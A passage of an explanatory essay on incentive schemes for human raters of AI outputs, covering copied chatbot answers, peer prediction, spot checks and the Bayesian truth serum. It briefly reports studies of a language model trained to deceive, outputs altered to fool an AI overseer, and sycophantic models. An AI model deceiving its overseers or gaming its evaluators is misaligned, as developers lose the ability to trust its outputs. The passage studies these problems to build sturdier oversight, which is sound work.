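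A stock of past mistakes is also limited to the kinds that somebody noticed. If nobody has caught the AI mishandling half-pennies, the stock will contain no such case.

The scheme has so far worked in simulation. On data from a survey of US voters, it cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80%. The simulated raters responded to bonuses as the model assumes, so a trial with people could turn out quite differently. The model also assumes that full effort always finds the error. That is plausible for Priya, who can run the patch, but Marta could try her hardest and still miss a planted rounding fault.

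### Raters who use their own AI

A rater can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer as her own, as some OpenAI contractors reportedly did. The developer then gets a model's judgement instead of the human judgement it paid for. If many raters use the same chatbot, they will all make the same mistakes.

Ordinary known-answer items may not catch raters who copy a chatbot's answers, and could even encourage copying. If a chatbot is right on 95% of these items and a careful rater on 90%, the rater who copies is more likely to earn the bonus. Planting errors in the output of the developer's own assistant may not help either, because raters could use an outside chatbot to correct them.

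A better test uses tasks that chatbots get wrong. Yin and colleagues suggest selecting such tasks when the developer does not control the assistant, although they warn that this can distort the mix of work. Suppose a developer hides 20 of them among a rater's items, each with two possible answers. A careful rater who is right 80% of the time will get about 16 right, someone guessing at random will get about 10, and someone copying a chatbot will get close to none. Random guessing would produce a score of three or lower only about once in 780 attempts, so a score that low suggests copying. It doesn't prove copying, because an honest rater who judges by appearance may be misled by the same things as the chatbot. The developer also has to replace the items whenever chatbots learn to solve them.

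The other approach is to monitor how raters work. Recchia and colleagues told the 106 freelancers not to use generative AI and had them record their screens while they did their research. If each freelancer spent 20 minutes on each of 48 questions, the group would produce about 1,700 hours of video, so a developer working at this scale could review only samples. Screen recordings also miss chatbot use on a rater's phone. If raters run patches inside the developer's own system, the developer can at least log whether they ran anything and which amounts they tried.

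### Rewarding an assistant for what it reveals

A developer that trains its own assistant also has to decide which information to reward. The rater could read what the assistant provides and score it by how much it seems to help her, but *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that this can discourage the assistant from adding context.

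Here is their example in payroll terms. Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that a new patch will underpay somebody this year. The assistant can tell her that the patch uses Python's built-in rounding, which raises her estimate to 40%. It can add that the firm's wages rarely end in half a penny, which lowers her estimate to 20%. Suppose the developer scores her forecasts with the logarithmic rule, which gives ln(x) if she put probability x on what happened.

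If the patch does underpay somebody, the first fact alone will have improved her score by ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, and both facts together by only ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69. She has to reward the assistant before she knows the outcome, so she averages over both outcomes using her updated belief:

first fact alone: 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31
both facts: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.04

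The assistant therefore earns about seven times as much by leaving out the context, although everything it tells her is true.

One of their solutions, recursive inspection, is for markets in which people buy information. Before paying for each item, the buyer sends an AI agent to inspect it. The agent can buy further information about that item, then information about that information, and so on to a fixed depth. It keeps everything it buys for later decisions, because a fact bought to check another may also change what the buyer should do. In one of their examples, a buyer learns that legumes are toxic and, one level down, that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent used the second fact only to assess the first and then discarded it, the buyer would choose rice even though boiled legumes would be better.

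Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, for a buyer who does not yet know what will be on offer, recursive inspection does at least as well in expectation as any other procedure that bases each decision only on the current offers and information already bought. This does not guarantee that the buyer makes the best choice given all the information in the market. The buyer may also regret paying to check a fact that they end up trusting.

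They propose a related scheme for training an assistant. One copy of the AI provides information, a second copy may add to it, and so on until no copy can raise its expected reward by adding more. The rater then uses all the information to judge how much each copy improved her decision, and rewards it accordingly. If the first copy mentions only the rounding function and the second adds the context, the first loses 0.05 and the second gains 0.09. If the first copy gives both facts at once, it gains 0.04 instead.

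This scheme can still suppress the truth when it is hard to defend. Suppose one fact correctly shows that patch B is better, another misleadingly seems to refute it, and both are easy to produce, but the rebuttal would cost 100 when the right choice is worth only 1. The first copy gains nothing by revealing the correct fact, because another copy would refute it and nobody would produce the rebuttal. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much the rater can lose this way, but have not yet done so. Their results also assume that the rater draws the right conclusion from everything she reads, whereas the freelancers who spent 20 minutes checking GPT-4's wrong answers became more convinced by them.

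## Paying raters for agreeing with one another

When an item has no known answer, a developer can base a rater's pay on how her verdict compares with other raters' verdicts. This approach is called peer prediction. Two raters who both test patch A see the same missing penny, so their agreement is some evidence that they tested it.

### Paying for plain agreement

Paying raters simply for matching a colleague can reward everyone for saying "sound" without looking, as the earlier £30 example showed. Suppose that 80% of the patches in a batch are sound, and that a rater who runs a patch reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the patch is sound or faulty. Two raters who both run a patch then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, while two who call every patch sound always agree.

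Plain agreement can also give a rater a reason to lie when all her colleagues are honest. Suppose that only 5% of patches are faulty and each rater's test is 90% accurate. When her test shows a fault, it is more likely to be a false alarm than a real one, and an honest colleague testing the same patch will report a fault only 36% of the time. She will match more often by saying "sound". As Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, plain agreement supports honesty only if a rater's colleague is most likely to have seen the same thing she did. At 90% accuracy, this condition fails when fewer than one patch in ten is faulty, which is when a report of a fault is most valuable.

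### Scoring the belief behind a verdict

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a payment method in which the rater gives only her verdict. The designer calculates what someone who had reached that verdict should expect another rater to say, then pays her by a proper scoring rule as if she had stated that expectation herself.

Return to the batch in which 80% of patches are sound. A rater whose test comes out "sound" should put the chance that an honest colleague says "sound" at 88%. If her test comes out "faulty", she should put it at 35%. With the quadratic rule, these figures give the following payments, as a share of the stake:

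| Her verdict | Colleague says "sound" | Colleague says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 0.985 | 0.228 |
| "Faulty" | 0.572 | 0.880 |

A rater who finds a fault expects to earn 0.77 if she reports it and 0.49 if she says "sound", so honesty is an equilibrium. It would still be one if faults were rarer, because the designer would recalculate the table.

Miller and colleagues note that the designer can scale the payments to reward effort. If the other raters are honest, a rater who calls every patch sound without looking expects to earn 0.79 of the stake, while one who runs each patch expects to earn 0.86. If running a patch costs her £4, a stake of about £55 makes running it worthwhile.

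To fill in the table, however, the designer has to know both the 80% and the 90%, and the raters have to believe the same figures. This is difficult for a new kind of output, when nobody knows how often it is faulty. The scheme also leaves in place the uninformed equilibrium, in which everybody says "sound". Each rater then earns 0.985 of the stake, which is more than they would earn for honest work, and also saves the £4.

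### Subtracting agreement that proves nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove the reward for always giving the same answer. Each rater judges several items, and the designer compares her with a colleague both on an item they share and on items they do not. In the simplest version, her score for a shared patch is

score = A − B

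where A is 1 if the two raters give the same verdict on the shared patch, and B is 1 if her verdict on another patch matches her colleague's verdict on a third. Otherwise A and B are 0. Nothing about the patches themselves can make verdicts on two different patches match, so B measures how often the raters would agree out of habit.

For raters who run every patch and report honestly, the averages are:

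agreement on the same patch: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
chance of saying "sound": 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
agreement on different patches: 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615
average score: 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205

Raters who always say "sound" agree on every shared patch and on every pair of different patches, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss a coin also average 0, even if they weight it so that they answer "sound" 74% of the time.

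More generally, if s is the share of sound patches and the two raters' accuracies are a and b, the average score works out at

2 × s × (1 − s) × (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

The average score rises with a rater's accuracy as long as her colleague does better than chance. At £20 a point, running a patch earns £4.10 on average, just enough to cover its £4 cost. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every score so that nobody owes money, which would bring the average payment to about £24 a patch. The average score falls as faults become rarer. If only one patch in a hundred is faulty, honest raters score 0.013 on average, and the designer has to pay about £316 a point to cover the same £4.

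Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works hard and reports honestly, no rater gains by doing otherwise, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. Raters earn the same in one other equilibrium, where everyone does the work and then reports the opposite of what they found, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unlikely in practice. The designer doesn't need to know how accurate the raters are or how many patches are sound.

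These results assume that there are only two possible answers, that every rater who makes an effort is right more than half the time, and that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing and can do no better than chance. They also assume that raters cannot collude, because they do not know who their colleagues are, and that the items look alike before anyone works on them. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that if raters can see in advance which items are hard, they have a reason to work on the easy ones and neglect the rest.

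The uninformed equilibrium still exists, although it now pays nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a designer can eliminate it by mixing in a few trusted raters who always work honestly, without knowing who they are, provided the pay per point is high enough. If everyone else says "sound" regardless and a rater has a 1% chance of being compared with a trusted colleague, running the patch earns her only 0.002 points on average. If running it costs her £4, she would need about £1,950 a point to do it.

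Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the method to more than two answers. Suppose raters can call a patch sound, slightly faulty or seriously faulty. Careful raters might often differ over how serious a fault is, so paying only for identical answers would waste information. The new mechanism, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would produce:

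Δ(x, y) = P(one rater says x and the other says y) − P(x) × P(y)

If Δ is positive, the pair counts as agreement. The designer then subtracts agreement across different items, as before. The designer needs to know only which pairs have a positive Δ. Shnayder and colleagues also give a version that learns this from reports on many items, with a slightly weaker guarantee.

They prove that no equilibrium pays more than honest reporting, and that raters who avoid the work earn strictly less. However, a rater may earn just as much without distinguishing between some answers. If "slightly faulty" counts as agreeing with "seriously faulty", and neither counts as agreeing with "sound", a rater can call every serious fault slight and earn the same. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition that rules this out, which is that no two answers have the same pattern of agreement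 with all the others.

### When every rater can see the layout

Dasgupta and Ghosh's lazy rater has only a coin to go on. A rater looking at a patch also has its layout. Suppose that half of the patches are neat, that everyone can see at a glance which ones, and that neatness has nothing to do with soundness. If all raters call the neat patches sound and the untidy ones faulty, they agree on every shared patch. On different patches they agree half the time, so they score

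1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

Copying the layout therefore earns nearly two and a half times as much as honest checking, and takes no effort. Better raters wouldn't solve the problem. Even if running a patch always gave the right verdict, honest raters would score only 0.32. Because 80% of the patches are sound, their verdicts would often match even on different patches, and the score subtracts that agreement.

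Everyone copying the layout is also an equilibrium. If only Priya runs the patches, her verdicts will match the others' no more often than chance, so she will score 0 and lose £4 on each patch.

If a low-effort signal does carry some information about quality, it weakens the incentive to do the work even in the honest equilibrium. Suppose a glance gives the right verdict 70% of the time, and Priya's colleagues all run the patches. She would score 0.102 for glancing and 0.205 for running them, so the extra reward for the work is half as large as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's model. The designer would have to pay £39 a point instead of £20 to make the work worthwhile for her.

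Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example from students grading one another's essays. Half of the essays are good, half are well written and half are long. Most good essays are well written, but length is unrelated to quality. Students who grade carefully judge quality correctly 70% of the time, while they are more accurate about features that are easier to see. Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula would pay them as follows:

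| What all students report on | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the argument | 70% | 0.08 |
| Writing | 90% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 |

Raters who are paid for agreeing with one another earn more by basing their judgements on features that are easier to see. This tempts raters of AI outputs to judge style instead of substance whenever they can see style more clearly.

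Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no detail-free mechanism based only on raters' reports can avoid this problem in every setting. The proof is short:

1. Take any such mechanism and two kinds of signal that raters could honestly report under it. One pays at least as well as the other.
2. Imagine a setting in which a glance produces the better-paying kind and careful work produces the other.
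3. The designer doesn't know how either signal behaves, so it cannot tell from the reports which one the raters are using.
4. Raters earn at least as much by reporting what they saw at a glance, and they save the cost of careful work. Every one of them is better off in the equilibrium where nobody works.

Peer prediction may still work in some settings despite the theorem. For every mechanism there is some setting in which the lazy equilibrium pays raters more, but in another setting careful work may pay enough to justify the effort and more than any low-effort signal would. A designer who doesn't know how raters' signals behave cannot tell which setting applies. Peer prediction looks unlikely to work for outputs that are hard to evaluate, because careful work takes a lot of effort and careful raters often disagree.

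### Checking some items instead

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's remedy is to spot-check a random share of reports. For these, the designer asks a trusted person to judge the same item and pays the rater according to whether the two judgements agree. For the other reports, the designer pays a fixed amount. Unlike a known-answer item, a spot check can come after the raters have answered, so they can't recognise which items count.

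The work is worth a rater's while under the same condition as with known-answer items, except that the trusted person's verdict replaces the known answer. Suppose the designer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's score at £100 a point, and the trusted person is also right 90% of the time. On a spot check, a rater who runs the patch averages 0.205 points, and one who copies an irrelevant layout averages 0. If running the patch costs the rater £4, the designer has to check about 20% of items. Running the patch is then the best choice whatever the other raters do.

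Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that paying raters for agreement on the items that aren't spot-checked increases the number of spot checks the designer needs, because the payments give raters a reason to stay with the group that the spot checks have to overcome. In the same example, each rater earns £50 on every item that isn't spot-checked if everyone copies the layout, but earns about £20.50 and spends £4 if everyone runs the patches. Honest work leaves the raters better off only if the designer spot-checks at least 67% of items.

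They prove that the same ordering holds for every detail-free peer-prediction mechanism they knew of, provided that raters can observe, with little effort, a signal that looks the same to everyone and takes each possible value equally often. For mechanisms that also ask raters to predict others' answers, the result requires a symmetric scoring rule.

Dasgupta and Ghosh, by contrast, had thought spot checks would waste too much effort at the scale needed. Much of the disagreement is about whether lazy raters have something to coordinate on. Comparing raters with one another takes little effort and works well when they don't, but it makes the problem worse when they do.

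The cost of trusted judgements matters too. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that the designer rewards raters with something free, such as marks or badges, and wants only to minimise spot checks. A developer paying cash could check fewer items and raise the stake. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a common scale for comparing peer prediction with spot checking. It rates a peer-prediction mechanism by the share of items that a spot-checking scheme would have to check against the true answer to perform equally well. Since one expert may cost more than several ordinary raters, a mechanism with a high rating could save a lot of money.

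Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a spot-checking system worked effectively over three years in a large class, where teaching assistants marked some of the essays that students had graded. A teaching assistant can usually tell whether an essay is good, but the payroll patches would be harder to check because the trusted person would have to run the code and think of the half-penny case.

### Paying for what a glance cannot show

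Kong and Schoenebeck try to reward careful work without using any trusted judgements. They assume that people who know more can predict what people who know less would say. In their example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa, but the answer is Maine. Someone who has looked it up knows both the answer and the common guess, while someone who is guessing knows only the common guess.

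A rater therefore gives her own verdict and may add the verdicts she thinks a less careful rater would give. A student grading an essay, for example, could submit one grade for the whole essay, another for its grammar, and a third based only on a quick reading. The designer pays more for the deeper judgements, but only for the information they add to the shallower ones.

Suppose the designer sorts the payroll patches into neat and untidy ones and applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's score within each group. Raters who judge by layout call every neat patch "sound" and every untidy one "faulty", so they score 0 in both groups. Honest raters still average 0.205, because layout is unrelated to soundness. In the essay example, sorting by writing would cut the score for judging writing from 0.32 to 0. It would also cut the score for judging quality, from 0.08 to about 0.05, because part of what careful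 graders agree on is visible in the writing.

The designer has to know which low-effort signals to sort by. If the designer sorts by layout but overlooks length, raters can still agree by all calling the shorter patches sound. Kong and Schoenebeck offer one mechanism that works with few items but requires the designer to know the whole hierarchy of signals. Another infers the hierarchy from raters' reports but requires each rater to judge many items. A third works for a single question but also requires the designer to know the hierarchy.

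The assumption about knowledge is reasonable for Priya. Once she has run patch A, she can easily predict what a colleague would think after only glancing at it. The assumption is less reasonable when raters know different things. An accountant may know how payroll rules treat half-pennies, while a programmer may know how Python stores them. Neither can predict the other's verdict, and the mechanism has no way to rank them.

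### What people do when their pay depends on others

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction on nearly 2,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. They used a scheme by Jurca and Faltings that includes Miller and colleagues' original as a special case. Players imagined they were children visiting one of two houses on Halloween. One house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70% of the time. Otherwise, both gave out gummy bears. Each player privately received a sweet from the same house and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid her according to how her claim compared with the others'. Each group played for 20 or 30 rounds.

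| Payment rule | Reward if all give the same answer | Average reward if all are honest | Most common uninformative equilibrium | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, "M&M's" pays best | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | All say "M&M's", 46% of games | About 5% |
| Three players, both answers pay alike | $1.50 | $0.98 | All say "gummy bears", 36% | Under 4% |
| Four players, giving the same answer is not an equilibrium | $0.80 | $0.90 | All answer at random, 11% | None |
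| Four players, the same answer pays badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | All say "M&M's", under 2% | None |

When a shared answer paid well, many groups settled on it even though the players could not talk to each other. When both answers paid the same, groups tended to settle on gummy bears, which players received slightly more often. The last two rules removed the incentive for everyone to give the same answer, but they did not get groups to answer honestly. Under the third rule, more than half of the players seemed to answer more or less at random, perhaps because the payments were too complicated to work out.

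Other participants played alone and received a fixed 90 cents a round whichever answer they gave. Two-thirds of them were honest throughout. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically, because it gives people a reason to look for answers that pay better than the truth.

The game made it easy for players to coordinate. They stayed in the same group for many rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each one. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable. The experiment did not test whether paying people for agreement makes them investigate, because each player could see her sweet without effort.

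Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, did test this, and their results were better. Their scheme treats each answer as a bet on how many others will give it. The designer announces the share of "yes" answers it expects, and pays

"yes": stake × (actual share of "yes" − expected share)
"no": stake × (expected share − actual share of "yes")

If the payroll raters answered honestly, an expected 74% of their answers would be "sound". On a sound patch, about 90% would say "sound", and those raters would each earn 0.16 of the stake. On a faulty patch, about 10% would say "sound", and those who said "faulty" would each earn 0.64. An honest rater would earn 0.205 of the stake on average, the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. The scheme works with a single question, but everyone has to accept the announced 74% as a fair starting point.

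In their first study, 210 US students chose between two boxes of coloured balls in each of ten tasks. Before choosing, they could count the zeros in a grid of digits to earn a draw from the box in use. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised the share of tasks in which people did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points. Paying for correct answers raised it by 23 points, so peer betting achieved nearly two-thirds of that effect without using known answers.

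The second study asked UK residents during the COVID-19 pandemic eight questions about breaking safety guidance, such as by standing too close to others in a queue. Each expected share came from the previous week's answers. More people admitted to breaking the guidance when paid by peer betting than when paid a flat fee. Nobody could check the answers, but people have more reason to hide such behaviour than to invent it, so the higher figures were probably closer to the truth.

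Participants in the box study could not see one another's choices and had no easy clue to which box was in use. Raters of AI outputs usually do have an easy clue, such as the output's layout. Baillon and colleagues cancel all bets when everyone gives the same answer, so raters who all based their answers on layout would earn nothing. But if one rater in twenty gave the opposite answer, the bets would stand, and the others would earn an average of 0.45 of the stake for relying on layout.

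### Peer prediction for AI feedback

When raters choose between two answers, the developer can shuffle the order separately for each rater. Raters who always pick the first answer then agree half the time, so they score 0 on Dasgupta and Ghosh's measure. Careful raters who are right 90% of the time agree 82% of the time and score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. But raters who always choose the tidier answer still agree every time and score 0.5.

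Manyika and colleagues designed a mechanism specifically for such comparisons, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. They want it to rule out uninformed equilibria, make honest reporting an equilibrium and reward effort competitively. When they presented it in 2025, they only hoped to prove that it had all three properties. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown's theorem limits what such a proof could show. If the mechanism is detail-free and uses only raters' reports, raters will do better in some settings by agreeing on how answers look. The mechanism could still exclude equilibria in which raters ignore the answers completely.

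Employers also often pay bonuses for passing a threshold, whereas most of the theory assumes that pay rises in proportion to the score. Zhang and colleagues show that threshold bonuses can undo the incentive to be honest. They examine, among other mechanisms, the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for agreement on rare answers. In the payroll example, a match on "sound" would score 1/0.74 = 1.35 and a match on "faulty" 1/0.26 = 3.85. An honest rater averages 1.53 and one who always says "faulty" averages 1, so honesty earns more under proportional pay. But if the employer instead gives a bonus for any score above 2, only a match on "faulty" earns it. If her colleague is honest, the honest rater gets the bonus 17% of the time, and the rater who always says "faulty" gets it 26% of the time.

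Zhang and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching a threshold, whatever that threshold is. Any bounded score can meet this standard if the designer converts it into a chance of winning a fixed prize, as the binarized scoring rule does. But the lottery adds a lot of luck, so a rater's pay reflects her effort less clearly. Splitting her items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each group partly restores the link between effort and pay.

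Their own mechanism, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear in a rater's reports. Suppose the designer expects 74 "sound" verdicts in 100 patches. If a rater says "sound" every time, the designer changes 26 of her answers at random, and she then agrees with an honest colleague on about 62 patches. An honest rater needs few changes and agrees with that colleague on nearly 82. In most of their tests with two possible answers, requiring equal numbers of each worked better than the alternatives. But if half the patches had a neat layout, raters who all judged by neatness would already give equal numbers of each answer, and would agree on every patch. The guarantee for thresholds also fails when there are more than two answers, and it holds for a rater only when her colleague is honest.

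Other researchers have used peer prediction to judge AI models directly. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several language models answer the same question, and another model, the expert, predicts one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer the expert reads receives

log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

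so it scores well if its answer helps to predict the others. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive. Further training on these scores then restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. When they instead asked a model to judge the answers directly, it did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. These results concern models, not human raters, and do not show how people would respond if their pay depended on such a score.

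Low-effort signals can be a problem for models too. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) ask an AI overseer whether two outputs come from the same source, rather than which is better. This held up better than direct judgements of quality when they altered the outputs to fool the overseer. But they warn that their guarantee can fail if models add the same useless material to their outputs.

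*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) removes the need for a second model by running the same one repeatedly. The score compares how often the model's answers match when it repeats a task with how often they match when it gets a new one. This suits a program that can start afresh each time, but a person would remember her earlier answer. The score also rewards any consistent information about the task, relevant or not. With the payroll figures, a model that reported only whether a patch was neat would average 1 on one of Robertson's scores, while a model that tested each patch with 90% accuracy would average 0.53.

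## Asking raters to predict what other raters will say

A designer who has no known answers can ask each rater for her own verdict and for the share of other raters she expects to give each answer. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way of paying raters for both responses. It works on a single item, and the designer doesn't need to know how often patches are faulty or how accurate raters are.

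### What a prediction adds to a vote

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Most said yes to both, but the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. Asking people how sure they were didn't help, because those who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident.

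They then modelled each question with people who reason perfectly from what they know. In both models, two-thirds of people say yes and are 67% sure, while the rest are 83% sure of "no". The right answers differ, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But people's predictions of the vote differ too. On average, they expect 81% to say yes about Philadelphia and 42% about Columbia, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted on the first question and more on the second.

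The same can happen with the payroll patches. Suppose that 80% of patches are sound and that a large group of raters tests each one on a few amounts. If a patch is faulty, 30% of raters find the fault. If it is sound, 5% report a fault by mistake, perhaps because they misread the pay rules. A rater who thinks she has found a fault should then be 60% sure that it is real, and should expect 80% of her colleagues to say "sound". A rater who has found nothing should expect 91% to say "sound".

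### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's scheme gives each rater the score

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

where k is the answer she gives, xⱼ is the share of raters who gave answer j, and pⱼ is the share she predicted. The remaining term, yₖ, is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for her answer. The first part, the information score, is positive if her answer is more common than raters predicted. The second part, the prediction score, is zero if her prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise. The designer chooses its weight, α.

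With the payroll figures, the information scores are:

| Verdict | If the patch is faulty | If it is sound | Expected by a rater who found a fault | Expected by a rater who found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 0.97 | −0.62 | 0.34 | −0.37 |
| "Sound" | −0.22 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

Both kinds of rater do best by being honest. Under plain agreement, a rater who found a fault would earn more by hiding it.

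Honest reporting is rewarded because a rater's own finding is evidence about what others will find. A rater who has found a fault expects 20% of her colleagues to report one, while a rater who has found nothing expects 9%. The rater who has found a fault therefore expects reports of a fault to be more common than the group predicts, since she thinks most of her colleagues have found nothing and will guess too low.

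This argument holds only if raters start from the same beliefs, though the designer need not know them. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 such schemes, that people in published datasets often start from very different beliefs. The argument also requires a large group, because the score compares predictions with the actual share of raters who give each answer. A prediction that one rater in 16 will find a fault can't match the actual share in a group of five.

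The scheme gives raters a modest incentive to do the work. If the other raters test each patch, a rater who says "sound" without testing it scores about 0.05 points less on average than one who tests it. If testing costs her £4, the designer has to pay about £80 a point to cover that.

It also leaves the uninformed equilibrium in place. If everyone says "sound" and predicts that everyone will, every score is zero. Scores are also zero if all raters judge by a layout that looks the same to all of them. This improves on Dasgupta and Ghosh's method, which paid raters more for copying the layout than for honest work. But Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that when α is 1, the scores in a group always add up to zero. Honest raters then also average zero, and they have spent £4 each. When α is 0.5, honest work would leave the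 group better off than everyone saying "sound" only if the designer paid more than about £205 a point.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The designer can also use the predictions to decide which verdict to believe. Prelec, Seung and McCoy propose choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose that 100 raters judge patch A, which is faulty. Seventy say "sound" and predict that 91% of raters will agree. Thirty say "faulty" and predict that 80% will say "sound". The average prediction for "sound" is

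0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 80% = 88%

"Sound" gets 70%, well below its predicted share, while "faulty" gets 30%, more than the predicted 12%. The rule therefore chooses "faulty", although a majority vote would choose "sound".

The proof for a question with two answers has three steps:

1. People vote for an answer when their evidence favours it enough, so an answer gets more votes when it is right than it would if it were wrong.
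2. Nobody is certain which is the case, so each person's prediction lies somewhere between those two vote shares.
3. The actual vote for the right answer is the higher of the two shares, so the average prediction falls short of it.

The proof assumes a very large group, and the rule can do badly with a small one. With the payroll figures, a patch is classed as faulty whenever more than 10% of raters report that it is. In a group of five, one mistaken report is enough to misclassify a sound patch, and the rule is right about 79% of the time, compared with 83% for a majority vote. With 101 raters, the rule is right 99% of the time and a majority vote 80%. NVIDIA's three to five ratings per item would be too few for this rule.

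Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. The state-capital questions suited the rule particularly well because each asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which tends to produce the mistake that the rule corrects. The rule made only 14% fewer errors on general-knowledge questions, where participants mostly predicted a near-even split, so it seldom overturned the majority.

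The researchers also asked art professionals whether works were worth more than $30,000. The average professional recognised a $100,000 work as expensive 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that shared knowledge once per voter, which biased the result against "expensive". The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by accepting "expensive" when about a quarter of the panel chose it.

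### When nobody is informed

This method pays people for knowing about popular errors. An informed minority's knowledge of the popular error helps the rule work, because the people who know about Harrisburg expect to be outvoted, which keeps the predicted vote for Philadelphia high. The payment is harder to justify when there is no informed minority, or when the minority does not realise that it is one.

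Suppose nobody tests a half-penny amount. Raters then say "sound" 95% of the time whether or not the patch is faulty, and predict that 95% of the others will too, so their votes contain no information about the fault. In a group of 100, the rule would call a patch faulty whenever more than five people happened to say "faulty", which would occur 38% of the time. The rule would be right about 57% of the time, while calling every patch sound would be right 80% of the time.

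Informed raters can also overestimate their colleagues. If the 30 who found the fault in patch A thought it obvious and predicted that only 10% of raters would say "sound", the average prediction for "sound" would fall to 67%. Because 70% actually said "sound", it would become the surprisingly popular answer. The informed raters don't need to be very accurate, though, because "faulty" would still win if they predicted that 30% would say "sound".

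A misinformed minority can sway the result as much as an informed one. If a fifth of programmers wrongly believed that exact decimal arithmetic had a bug, and thought that few others had heard of it, the rule would reject patch B. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

Groups of language models seem to lack the informed minority that the rule needs. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, asked five models for 25 answers each to yes-or-no questions, and separately for predictions of how language models would answer. The surprisingly popular rule did not consistently improve on a single answer. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time. Those questions were in the exam because leading models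 had failed them, so an answer that models favour is more likely than usual to be wrong. More broadly, the models tend to make the same mistakes. They even tended to choose the same letter when the prompt was a string of random characters.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also found that the rule did no better than a majority vote when the raters were models, but suggests this is because capable models have less of the bias that the rule corrects in people. The two explanations could apply to different questions. The rule can help only when the most popular answer is wrong and some models know the right one, so it wouldn't help on questions that all the models get right or on those where they all make the same mistake.

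Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* reports the result closest to the payroll case. Four models judged 871 code-review items, and every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. But the stated confidence matched actual accuracy better, with a calibration error 21% to 32% lower. A developer could use that confidence to decide which patches to send to a human.

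The truth serum looks more useful when a model has the right answer but doesn't give it. Mytsyk and colleagues used the score to train a small model not to give in to users who state a wrong opinion. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Training rewarded each response by its truth-serum score within the group, without checking it against the correct answer. On the test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. These results come from a single training run and 100 test questions. The score can bring out an answer the model already has, but it cannot correct an error that all 64 responses share.

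### Before-and-after reports and simple bets

Witkowski and Parkes proposed a scheme in 2012 that needs neither a large group nor shared starting beliefs. A rater predicts what a colleague will find, inspects the item, and then predicts again. The designer infers her verdict from the direction her prediction moved, and pays her for both predictions using a proper scoring rule.

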